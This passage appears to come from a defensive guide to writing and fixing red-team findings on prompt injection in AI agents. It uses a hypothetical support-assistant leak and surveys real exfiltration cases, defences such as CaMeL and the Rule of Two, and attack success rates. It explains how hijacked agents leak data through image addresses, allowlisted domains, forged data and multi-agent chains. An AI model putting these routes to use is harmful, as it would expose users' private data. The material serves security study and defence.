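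Closing the gap would not fix the root cause, because the model would still be as easy to mislead. There may be several ways to close a gap. For example, the company could block outside images or show staff each draft as plain text. A tester who describes the gap as "no AI firewall" has restated a recommendation as a missing product, without saying what that product should have stopped.

### Five states of a control

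The same control can fail in different ways. The table shows five states of the shop's approval rule that could each explain a forbidden refund.

| State | At the shop | Repair | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No refund needs approval | Build the control | The system's owner, who has to fund it |
| Does not cover this route | Refunds requested by email need approval, but refunds triggered by a product review don't | Extend the rule to reviews | The engineers who connected the reviews |
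| Misconfigured | Someone set the limit to $2,000 instead of $200 | Correct the setting and restrict who can change it | The administrator |
| Applied and defeated | The agent pays $450 as three refunds of $150 | Strengthen the rule, for example with a daily total | Whoever designed the control |
| Worked, but nobody saw the alert | A monitor flagged ten refunds to one bank account and emailed an unread mailbox | Send the alert to someone who can stop payments | Security operations |

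Recording the wrong state wastes work. If the report lists the mistyped limit as "absent", the owner may pay for a second approval system. If it lists the split refund as "misconfigured", the administrator will find the limit set correctly and close the finding.

The team should test the control with honest requests first. OWASP advises this because otherwise testers can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. If an honest $300 refund goes through without approval, the rule is absent or misconfigured. If a person has to approve the honest refund but the hostile one goes through without approval, the attack has either defeated the rule or avoided it.

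OWASP also recommends sending requests straight to a tool's access check, without involving the model. If the payment tool issues an unapproved $450 refund when a tester calls it directly, the approval rule may exist only in the model's instructions, and OWASP does not regard such a rule as enforced against injection. The report should list the rule as absent because "defeated", though defensible, would invite someone to reword the instructions instead of fixing the payment tool.

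A control that misses an attack route can be hard to identify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a classifier that passes requests with possible cybersecurity risks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When an automated attacker tried to hijack Fable 5.1 in coding tasks, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were on those requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijack. Blaming Fable 5.1 would have led engineers to fix the wrong model. The comparison may be unfair to Opus 4.8, because the classifier may have sent it the harder attacks. On a fixed set of known attacks, the two models did about equally well.

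One attack can also get past several controls that fail in different ways. EchoLeak defeated Microsoft's injection classifier and got past a link filter that didn't cover every way of writing a link. The list of approved domains was arguably misconfigured, because it included a Teams service that would fetch outside addresses.

### The step-removal test

When several controls fail on one attack path, the team has to decide which ones matter. For each step, it should ask which control would have stopped the attack there and whether the attacker could still have caused the same harm by another route.

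| Step in SA-07 | Control that would break the path | Route that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A stranger emails support | Filter out hostile emails | Wordings that the filter misses |
| 2. The assistant treats the text as an instruction | A model that resists injection | Wordings that still work on the model |
| 3. It looks up another customer | The tool opens only the sender's record | A customer forwards the hostile text to support, and her own details leak |
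| 4. It puts the details into an image address | Remove outside addresses from drafts | Addresses written in a way the filter misses; details in the text of the reply |
| 5. The preview loads the image | Block outside images | Details in the text of the reply, if staff approve it |

Disconnecting the lookup tool would close the finding by itself, but the assistant could then answer only from public help pages. The smallest set of controls that closes the finding and lets the assistant keep doing its job is the image block plus the restricted lookup tool. With the image block alone, a hurried staff member could still approve a reply that gives the attacker another customer's address. If only the lookup tool were restricted, the preview could still leak the details of a customer who forwards a suspicious message to ask whether it is genuine.

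The mail system should verify the sender and pass the result to the tool, which should reply only to the verified address. The tool can't rely on the sender's name shown in the email, because an attacker can forge it. Even with this restriction, a manipulated assistant could draft a reply containing a link that sends the customer's details to the attacker when she clicks it. That attack works only if a staff member approves the reply and the customer clicks the link, so it belongs under remaining risk.

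The existing approval rule was in force but did not cover this route, because the leak comes before approval.

### Why "the model obeyed hostile text" is not enough

In SA-07, the model obeyed hostile text, but that is the root cause rather than the control gap. The model obeys hostile text in every prompt injection finding, so the owner couldn't use that description to choose between repairs.

The larger problem is that no model resists every attack. Fable 5.1 had one of the lowest failure rates when Anthropic published its figures in September 2026. On a benchmark of 37 scenarios run by the security company Gray Swan, attacks against it succeeded 0.1% of the time in one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Among other developers' models, the best figure within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's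 own result on a different test, a failure rate of almost 3%.

These rates also depend on which attacks are tested. Claude Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0%, the figure Schneier quoted in July, to 4.8% in September, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results.

Persistent attackers do much better. Gray Swan trained two versions of an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave each version 200 attempts per scenario against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's probes are an extra safeguard that inspects tool output before the model acts on it.

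| Attacker | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger version | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Against the stronger version, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but protected only two scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers usually can't practise on the target, and they risk detection with each attempt. That is fair, though anyone can email a shop's support address and study the replies.

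Any action that can do serious harm, such as paying money or disclosing an address, therefore needs at least one barrier that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Making the model more resistant to attack reduces the chance of a loss, but a barrier such as a daily refund limit can limit the size of the loss even if an attacker finds a wording that works every time.

A person's approval doesn't always count as such a barrier. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary of the complaint, a hijacked agent writes the evidence the person relies on to decide. The screen should take the order date and amount directly from the shop's records. OWASP also suggests testing whether false urgency or repetition leads people to approve bad requests.

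### The case for relying on the model

The strongest results of 2026 support relying more on models. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). When Fable 5.1 controlled a computer through its graphical interface, an attacker trained on the test cases succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. No attack succeeded in 110 browser scenarios with Anthropic's auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that checks outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both.

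Hard barriers also block some legitimate work. Suppose 30 of the 300 people who email support each day write from an address that isn't on their customer record. A restricted lookup tool can't help them, and if each reply takes five extra minutes, staff spend another two and a half hours a day on email. A coding agent limited to approved sites might be of little use for some of its work.

This objection holds where mistakes do little harm. If the worst outcome is an odd draft that staff delete, a good model is enough protection. The objection is weaker where losses could be large, because most of the good results come from tests using attacks that somebody had already collected. The browser attacks, for instance, came from tests on the older Claude Opus 4.7 and were not adapted to auto mode. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated common robustness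 tests, so OpenAI trained an AI to find new attacks. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Vendors have an interest in such results, but OpenAI doesn't gain from conceding that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reports it did in December 2025.

For the support assistant, spending two and a half hours a day to protect up to 800 home addresses is reasonable. An owner who disagrees can accept the risk, but the finding should still name the missing barrier so that he knows what he is choosing not to build.

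### Detection gaps

A detection gap means that the company had no record of a harmful step, or that no suitable person learned of it in time. Users can't be expected to raise the alarm. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that no model resisted every attack in the public competition on concealed hijacks. In SA-07, the only sign a staff member sees might be a missing picture.

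For SA-07, the company should log each lookup with the email's sender and the customer whose record the tool opened. It should also keep every raw draft and every outside address that the preview requests. An alert that fires when the sender and customer don't match and the draft contains an outside address would produce far fewer false alarms than one that checks only for a mismatch. The 30 people a day who write from another address would set off the mismatch-only alert, and staff would soon ignore it.

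The alert should reach someone on duty who can switch off the preview, and then whoever decides whether to notify the regulator. OWASP allows testers to consider response time when an attack succeeds but triggers an alert. If the shop's refunds leave the bank the next morning, an employee who sees the alert overnight can cancel them. Leaked addresses can't be recovered, but a quick response could protect most of the 800 customers on the attacker's list, because he needs a separate email for each.

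During the test, the red team should note which alerts fired, who acknowledged them and how long that took. It should also check that the agent can't suppress or alter its own logs, which OWASP also recommends. If nobody noticed the 14 leaks in SA-07, the finding should list a detection gap alongside the other two, because blocking images would not close that gap.

### Tying the gap to a control catalogue

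A control catalogue is a published list of safeguards, usually numbered. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, covers both how strong a safeguard is and how much confidence an organisation can have in it. A red-team finding helps the organisation judge that confidence, because it may show that a control the organisation thought it had did not work for one tool.

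To map a gap, the team states what the missing control should have done, then looks for a framework entry with that function. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, helps because it links safeguards for agents to codes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes. For example, it uses PR.AA-05 for limits on an agent's access and PR.IR-01 for a strict list of permitted network addresses.

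| Gap in SA-07 | State | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool opens any customer's record | Absent | PR.AA-05 | AC-6, least privilege |
| Preview loads images from any address | Absent | PR.IR-01, a loose fit | AC-4, information flow enforcement |
| No alert about mismatched lookups, if the test confirms this | Absent | DE.CM, continuous monitoring | SI-4, system monitoring |

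PR.IR-01 fits loosely because the agencies apply it to the agent's own network access. In SA-07, the request comes from a staff member's browser.

The mapping helps an auditor compare findings without studying each attack. If AC-6 appears in four findings from three systems, the company probably gives its agents too much access in general. The auditor can also check the findings against the company's claim that AC-6 is in place. But the code can't replace the description, because AC-6 applies to every account in the company and the finding concerns one lookup tool.

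Some gaps have no closely matching control. SI-10 in SP 800-53 covers checking that input is valid, but a hostile email in ordinary English is valid input. Incident categories pose a similar problem. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take, and they count an attacker's injected text as an instruction. A company that recorded only control incidents would therefore not record SA-07.

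NIST plans to fill some of these gaps with overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project page listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so red teams had no agent overlay to cite. The NIST draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks and mitigations and is open for comment until 18 December. Red teams can use its shared terms to describe a finding, but it is not a set of controls to audit against.

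Guidance from other organisations is more useful for now. The OWASP AI Exchange, an online guide, lists controls that suit the approval and detection gaps well, such as #OVERSIGHT for human review and #MONITOR USE for logging. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix had 243 control objectives when it first appeared in July 2025. It indicates who is responsible for each one, such as the model's provider or the company that built the application, which helps when the gap lies with a supplier.

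OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines the points at which an agent platform lets outside software check an action, and how a company can enforce its policies there while the agent runs. A red team can cite it when proposing where to put a missing control, but not as the missing control itself. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification addresses much the same problem, which Microsoft describes as enforcement scattered across prompts, classifiers and application code. Both use the initials ACS, so a finding should give the full name.

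## Remediation patterns and what each one guarantees

A remediation pattern describes a repair for a control gap generally enough that engineers can apply it to every system with the same kind of attack path. It has six entries. The example below covers half of SA-07, the support assistant's leak through an image address.

| Entry | Example: block outside images |
|---|---|
| Path it breaks | Hostile text makes a model put private data into an image address, and the software showing the answer loads that address without a click |
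| Conditions it needs | The company controls every screen that shows the answer, including mobile apps and notification emails |
| Change made | Those screens load images only from a company server that holds fixed pictures and never fetches outside addresses |
| Guarantee | Showing an answer sends no image request to an outsider, whatever the model writes |
| Cost | Staff can't see pictures hosted elsewhere, such as a courier's delivery photo |
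| Check | Put a test image address into a draft by hand, open it on every screen and look for a request in the test server's log |

A remediation pattern applies more widely than a patch. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak protected Copilot's users but didn't change any other company's email assistant. Blocking a phrase from the hostile email is narrower still, because it stops only that wording. General advice such as "validate input" is too broad. It doesn't identify an attack path or a specific change, so nobody can check whether an engineer has followed it.

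A guarantee is a statement that stays true whatever the model writes, as long as its conditions hold. Some useful measures can't provide a guarantee because they depend on the judgement of a model or classifier. For those, the entry should give a measured success rate and describe the attacker used to measure it.

### Filters and training lower a rate

An input filter is a classifier that screens text before the model reads it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a fixed attack, then gave an AI model six rounds to improve that attack, with only each version's success rate as feedback. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, the fixed attack never got past a filter called PIGuard, but the improved attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Success against another filter, DataFilter, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, also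 cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that it needed.

The filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Against PIGuard, the improved attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. When an agent answers customers' emails, the emails largely determine what it does, so a support desk is a poor place to rely on a filter.

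Stronger attacks can defeat defences that did well in their original tests. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises work by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The 500 people in an accompanying competition defeated all 12.

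Training the model further also lowers the rate, but mainly for the kinds of attack the training covers. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), instructions planted in data hijacked an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defence in only 0.2% of attempts. Text forged to look like trusted data, such as a false author's name on a comment, succeeded in 49.1%. A filter detected none of the 108 forgeries, which contained no instruction for it to find.

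Filters and training are still worth having where they add little overhead, because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the other barriers. For example, PIPETTE greatly reduced the number of tasks that a persistent attacker could hijack. But if a filter is the only fix proposed in a finding, the wording should be "reduces", not "prevents".

### Closing the routes out

An attacker who wants to steal data needs a way to send it out. Willison considers that route generally the easiest part of his "lethal trifecta" to remove. Besides blocking images, a company can show links as plain text and let the agent's computer connect only to hosts on an approved list.

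An agent that has to browse the web needs a looser rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests letting a travel assistant visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. This prevents the agent from leaking data, such as a customer's phone number, by adding it to an address. The agent's choice of address could still reveal something, but only to someone who can see the visits.

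The guarantee covers only the routes that the company has closed. In Owiredu-Ashley's test, an agent that lost its email tool sent the attacker's message through a calendar invitation instead. A reply to the attacker is also a route out, even when staff read it first. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that a hijacked assistant can encode data in invisible characters. A careful employee could therefore approve a harmless-looking draft that contains another customer's phone number. Removing invisible characters from drafts closes that route, but the assistant could still hide a number in ordinary words.

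Closing the routes by which data can leave also doesn't prevent harmful actions inside the system. In deployment C, the assistant can issue refunds, so the attacker gets the money without any data leaving through the preview.

### Acting with the requesting user's permissions

This pattern limits the agent to what the person making the request could do. For a shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest either asking customers for their credentials when the agent tries to act, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. If the database enforces the limit, nobody can get more access through the agent than they would have without it, whatever the model does.

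It can be hard to tell who the requesting user is. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent acts. In SA-07, an employee opens the console, but a customer makes the request. The lookup tool has to run with the customer's permissions, because with the employee's it could still open all 40,000 records even after the repair.

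Even then, the pattern doesn't protect the requesting user from hostile text. In EchoLeak, Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, and the data still reached the attacker.

Some systems further limit permissions to what the current task needs. Progent derives a list of allowed tool calls from the user's request. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, and 7.7% of the improved attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. Progent defends less well against forged data, which can change the details of a call that the list allows.

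Hand-written rules can also work well for a few sensitive resources. In *LivePI* (2026), adding seven rules for resources such as cryptocurrency wallet credentials cut attack success to 0%. The rules caused little trouble on 123 ordinary tasks, but they didn't cover many of the tools used in those tasks. A company with a larger number of sensitive resources should expect more interruptions.

### Separating the reader from the actor

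Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | In the request, select the wrong action; in the results, nothing | Requests that the list doesn't cover |
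| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Alter the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email | The ability to change course after reading something |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no; another component combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document | Tasks that don't split into separate pieces |
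| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text; a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools | Falsify the values that the quarantined model returns | Plans that depend on understanding the text |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a complete program, which calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify the values that the program handles | Cases that the program didn't anticipate |
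| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion, such as a database query | Details of the request that would have improved the answer |

Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent that reads a hostile file could follow instructions in it to send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, an isolated model reads each file and answers only whether that file is an invoice. The hostile file could still be wrongly labelled an invoice and sent to accounts, but it can't affect what happens to any other file.

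In the dual LLM design, ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in named variables. The privileged model, which controls the tools, can issue a command such as "send the text in variable 1 to John" without receiving the text, so an instruction hidden in the text can't reach that model.

Several of these designs rely on the request itself being trustworthy. At a support desk, the request comes from a stranger, so a planner that reads it is exposed to any malicious instructions it contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend only the action-selector and context-minimisation designs for a customer service chatbot.

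The company in SA-07 could avoid the problem by writing the plan itself. Ordinary software would find the verified sender's record and give it, with the email, to a quarantined model, which would draft a reply for staff. The email could no longer influence which record the software opens. But the assistant couldn't look up anything outside the plan, such as an order the customer's husband placed.

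### CaMeL and its cost

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is a code-then-execute system that also tracks where data came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the weakness CaMeL addresses in the dual LLM design, which he proposed in 2023. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model never sees the address, so it sends the document to the attacker.

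CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.
3. Any value calculated from an untrusted value inherits its label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as "send email only to trusted recipients".

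The false address came from the notes, so the interpreter doesn't send the document there automatically. It can ask the user to approve the address.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) distinguishes two guarantees that a report could easily confuse. Control-flow integrity means outside text can't add an action to the plan. Data-flow security means outside text can't corrupt the values the plan uses. Separating the models provides only control-flow integrity, and data-flow security also requires the labels and policies.

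Their own system, which operates a computer through its screen, shows the difference. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program with about 40 branches for situations that might arise. An attacker can't add a branch, but can use a fake cookie notice in an advertisement to make the agent follow an existing one to the attacker's website. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

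The forged-data tests measured both guarantees. Strict CaMeL also tracks values that depend on untrusted data indirectly, through a condition in the program. Randomised field names contain a code that outsiders can't predict, which makes trusted fields harder to forge.

| Defence on GPT-5.2 | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
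| Randomised field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL let through 25% of these attacks without policies and 23.1% with ordinary policies. The policies helped so little because a bug dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* is therefore also a good argument for the "check" entry, since a sound design can still have a faulty implementation.

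Other measurements of CaMeL's task completion vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo under the strict default policy. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

The results are better with strong models and good preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers gave the planner a description of what each tool returns, which it needs because it writes its program before seeing any output. But they ran CaMeL without data policies, so these figures leave out part of the performance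 loss from full protection.

An attack success rate can also be low because the agent often fails at the user's task. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection with the model MiniMax-M2.7 came from runs in which the user's task also failed. The program typically retrieved the data and stopped before using it. An evaluation should therefore count the runs in which the task succeeded and the attack failed.

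CaMeL also does little to help when the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could carry out any instruction it found, so without policy checks the file's author could choose the agent's actions. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

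CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a chain of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider, although each agent had followed its own rules.

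The repair gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the separate channels. The separate channels lowered task completion by another 3.2 points. The purchasing agents described earlier, where text from a website became an order, need this repair more than they need digital signatures.

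In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the agent write programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type can limit what it may do. Before a program runs, a checker rejects it if it breaks the policy, and an agent can't give a sub-agent more freedom than it has. One policy they suggest, which would suit a support desk, gives each customer a sub-agent that can access only that customer's data. They report that their agent completes more tasks on AgentDojo than CaMeL does. The drawback is that developers have to write the whole application in such a language, not just the agent's part.

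### Approval, and whether anyone reads the request

Requiring approval guarantees that a consequential action won't happen until a person clicks. It doesn't guarantee that the person has read the request.

Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This proves little by itself, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

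Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it compared the testers with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own code or data at risk, so support staff might examine a refund more carefully than the testers examined a command. But the fall from 17% to 5% is a serious warning for any company that plans to ask the same employee for hundreds of approvals a day.

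People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, it makes sense to ask rarely and about something the person understands. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes sorting actions into risk tiers. For a change within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder, the system would ask for a quick confirmation only if untrusted data affected the details.

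The explanation shown with a request can also mislead the reviewer. In the forged-data tests, an automated monitor referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but for 13 of those it gave a reason unrelated to the forgery. A reviewer who checked that reason and found nothing wrong might then approve the attack.

### Forbidding dangerous combinations

Meta's Agents Rule of Two limits what an agent can combine. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

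- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's email. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions for the assistant to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The designers can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, B by giving it no real private data, or C by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the message. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

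Willison likes the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as data theft, while his own "lethal trifecta" covers only data theft. But in a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, he correctly objects that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe. Suppose the shop has an agent that reads product reviews and publishes replies, with no access to private data. A hostile review could make it promise every customer a refund.

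Meta concedes that the rule doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or lesser harms such as misinformation, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user confirms a warning without thinking. The rule's reliance on sessions is also a weakness, because an assistant that saves notes can carry a forged supplier's bank details from one session into the next. A company therefore has to treat saved notes as untrustworthy input too.

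SA-07 shows how a company could apply the rule and still get the wrong answer. The assistant reads strangers' emails (A) and customer records (B), but it has no tool for sending email, so a designer working from the tool list would conclude that it lacks C. However, the preview supplies C by requesting images from outside servers, which the designer would have noticed by following the attack path to its end.

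### Choosing the repair for SA-07

The table compares the realistic options for the support assistant. The times are assumptions for this example.

| Repair | Time | What it prevents | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outside images in the preview | Same day | Leaks through images when staff open a draft | Pictures hosted elsewhere |
| Disconnect the lookup tool | Same day | All access to customer records through the assistant | Every answer that depends on a record |
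| Filter incoming email | One week | Nothing for certain; fewer attacks succeed | Some genuine emails |
| Ask staff to approve each lookup | One week | Lookups that staff notice are wrong | Staff time for up to 300 approvals a day |
| Restrict lookups to the verified sender | Three weeks | Any email opening another customer's record | Automatic help for 30 people a day who write from other addresses |
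| Replace drafting with a fixed list of replies | Two months | Customer data in any text the model writes | Individually written replies |

Blocking outside images is the best first step because it takes a day and costs little. Disconnecting the lookup tool is just as quick, but the company should save that for an emergency, such as finding evidence in the logs that someone is already using the attack.

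Restricting the lookup tool stops one person's email from exposing another customer's record, whatever the email's wording and whatever route the data would take out, including routes nobody has found. The image block is still necessary to protect customers who forward a hostile email. A fixed list of replies would protect them too, but it is hard to justify because the two cheaper repairs prevent both leaks, and staff would lose the drafts they bought the assistant to write.

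During the three weeks before the lookup restriction is ready, staff approval is the main barrier against a reply that contains someone else's address, and the evidence on approvals suggests it is a weak one. Ordinary software could help by removing invisible characters from each draft, comparing every address and phone number with the sender's record, and holding any draft that doesn't match. A disguised number could still get through, so this check is only a temporary measure.

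For deployment C, the company should instead start by switching off automatic refunds and account changes, because blocking images wouldn't stop any refunds. Once the refund tool can act only on the verified sender's account, an attacker can no longer use it on the other 800 customers on his list. He could still talk the agent into refunding his own order, so the company would also need refund limits.

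For deployment B, the finding should include the guarantee and the condition it depends on: "After both changes, an email can't make the assistant open another customer's record, and opening a draft can't send data out through an image. This depends on the mail system verifying senders correctly. A hostile email could still make a draft wrong or misleading."

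## Reusing a repair across applications and checking that it holds

A company that blocks outside images in its support assistant may have the same leak in its other assistants. The repair transfers to another application if three conditions hold:

- the application has the same kind of attack path
- its engineers have a place to put the same control
- the control can rely on the same assumptions about whom to trust

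The repair does transfer between GitHub Copilot Chat and Amp Code, two assistants for programmers. Copilot Chat could leak a programmer's code through an image address until June 2024, when GitHub stopped it from showing images from untrusted domains (Willison, 2024). The security researcher Johann Rehberger later found that an old demonstration attack also worked on Amp, as he describes in *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The makers of both products control the window that shows the answer, and neither assistant needs images from untrusted domains to help someone write code. GitHub's repair would therefore suit Amp, whose maker has since fixed the leak.

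OpenAI's repair to the ChatGPT web app didn't protect the phone app, although it appeared to. In December 2023, OpenAI added a check called url_safe, which the web app used to confirm with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before showing the image. The server could have checked addresses for any version of ChatGPT, but each app had to request the check, and the iPhone app didn't. Rehberger pointed this out at the time in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* and suggested running the check entirely on the server. OpenAI's new Mac and Android apps still launched with the same flaw in 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The attack path and trust assumptions were the same, but the control was in a part of the product that the other apps didn't share.

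### The same leak in one assistant after another

On 8 April 2023, Rehberger told Microsoft that a comment on a web page could make Bing Chat put secrets from that page into an image address. Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed this, and his old attacks no longer worked. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* lists four Bing addresses from which images could still load. OpenAI received its report on 9 April and at first decided not to fix the flaw, according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*.

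Anthropic fixed the same leak in Claude. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes a variant that Microsoft then had to fix in another of its own products. Microsoft had not applied its Bing Chat repair to every product that needed it.

The leaks continued through 2025 and 2026. Willison's running list, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, includes GitLab's assistant in May 2025, Salesforce's Agentforce that September and the email app Superhuman in January 2026. In May 2026 he added Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. When the user opened such an email, the images in it could send data to an attacker. Some of these products had no effective block on outside images, while others exempted a list of permitted addresses that an attacker could use.

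### How a permitted address reopens the route

A list of permitted addresses protects data only if outsiders can't receive it through any address on the list. Vendors have often permitted a domain because they trusted the company that owned it, without checking whether outsiders could receive data through it.

Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form's address can contain a completed answer, and loading that address submits the answer. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains how a hostile email made the assistant insert such an address as an image, so the victim's browser sent the contents of other emails to the attacker's form. ChatGPT accepted addresses on windows.net, where anyone can open a Microsoft storage account and read its access logs. Rehberger reported that gap in October 2024 and could still exploit it in August 2025,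 according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*.

Other permitted sites forward requests to other addresses. EchoLeak used a Teams service this way, and Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) used Bing's image search, which fetches any image URL it receives. Microsoft had left the same Bing domain open in Bing Chat three years earlier. The Hacker News (2025) describes Bing advertising links that hid their real destinations from ChatGPT's check.

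A trusted address can also get a new owner. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data from Agentforce. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

OpenAI now tries to avoid the problem by checking whole addresses instead of domains. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), an agent can load an address automatically only if an independent index of public web pages already contains it. An address with a customer's phone number added to the end would not be in the index, so the agent would try another site or the user would see a warning.

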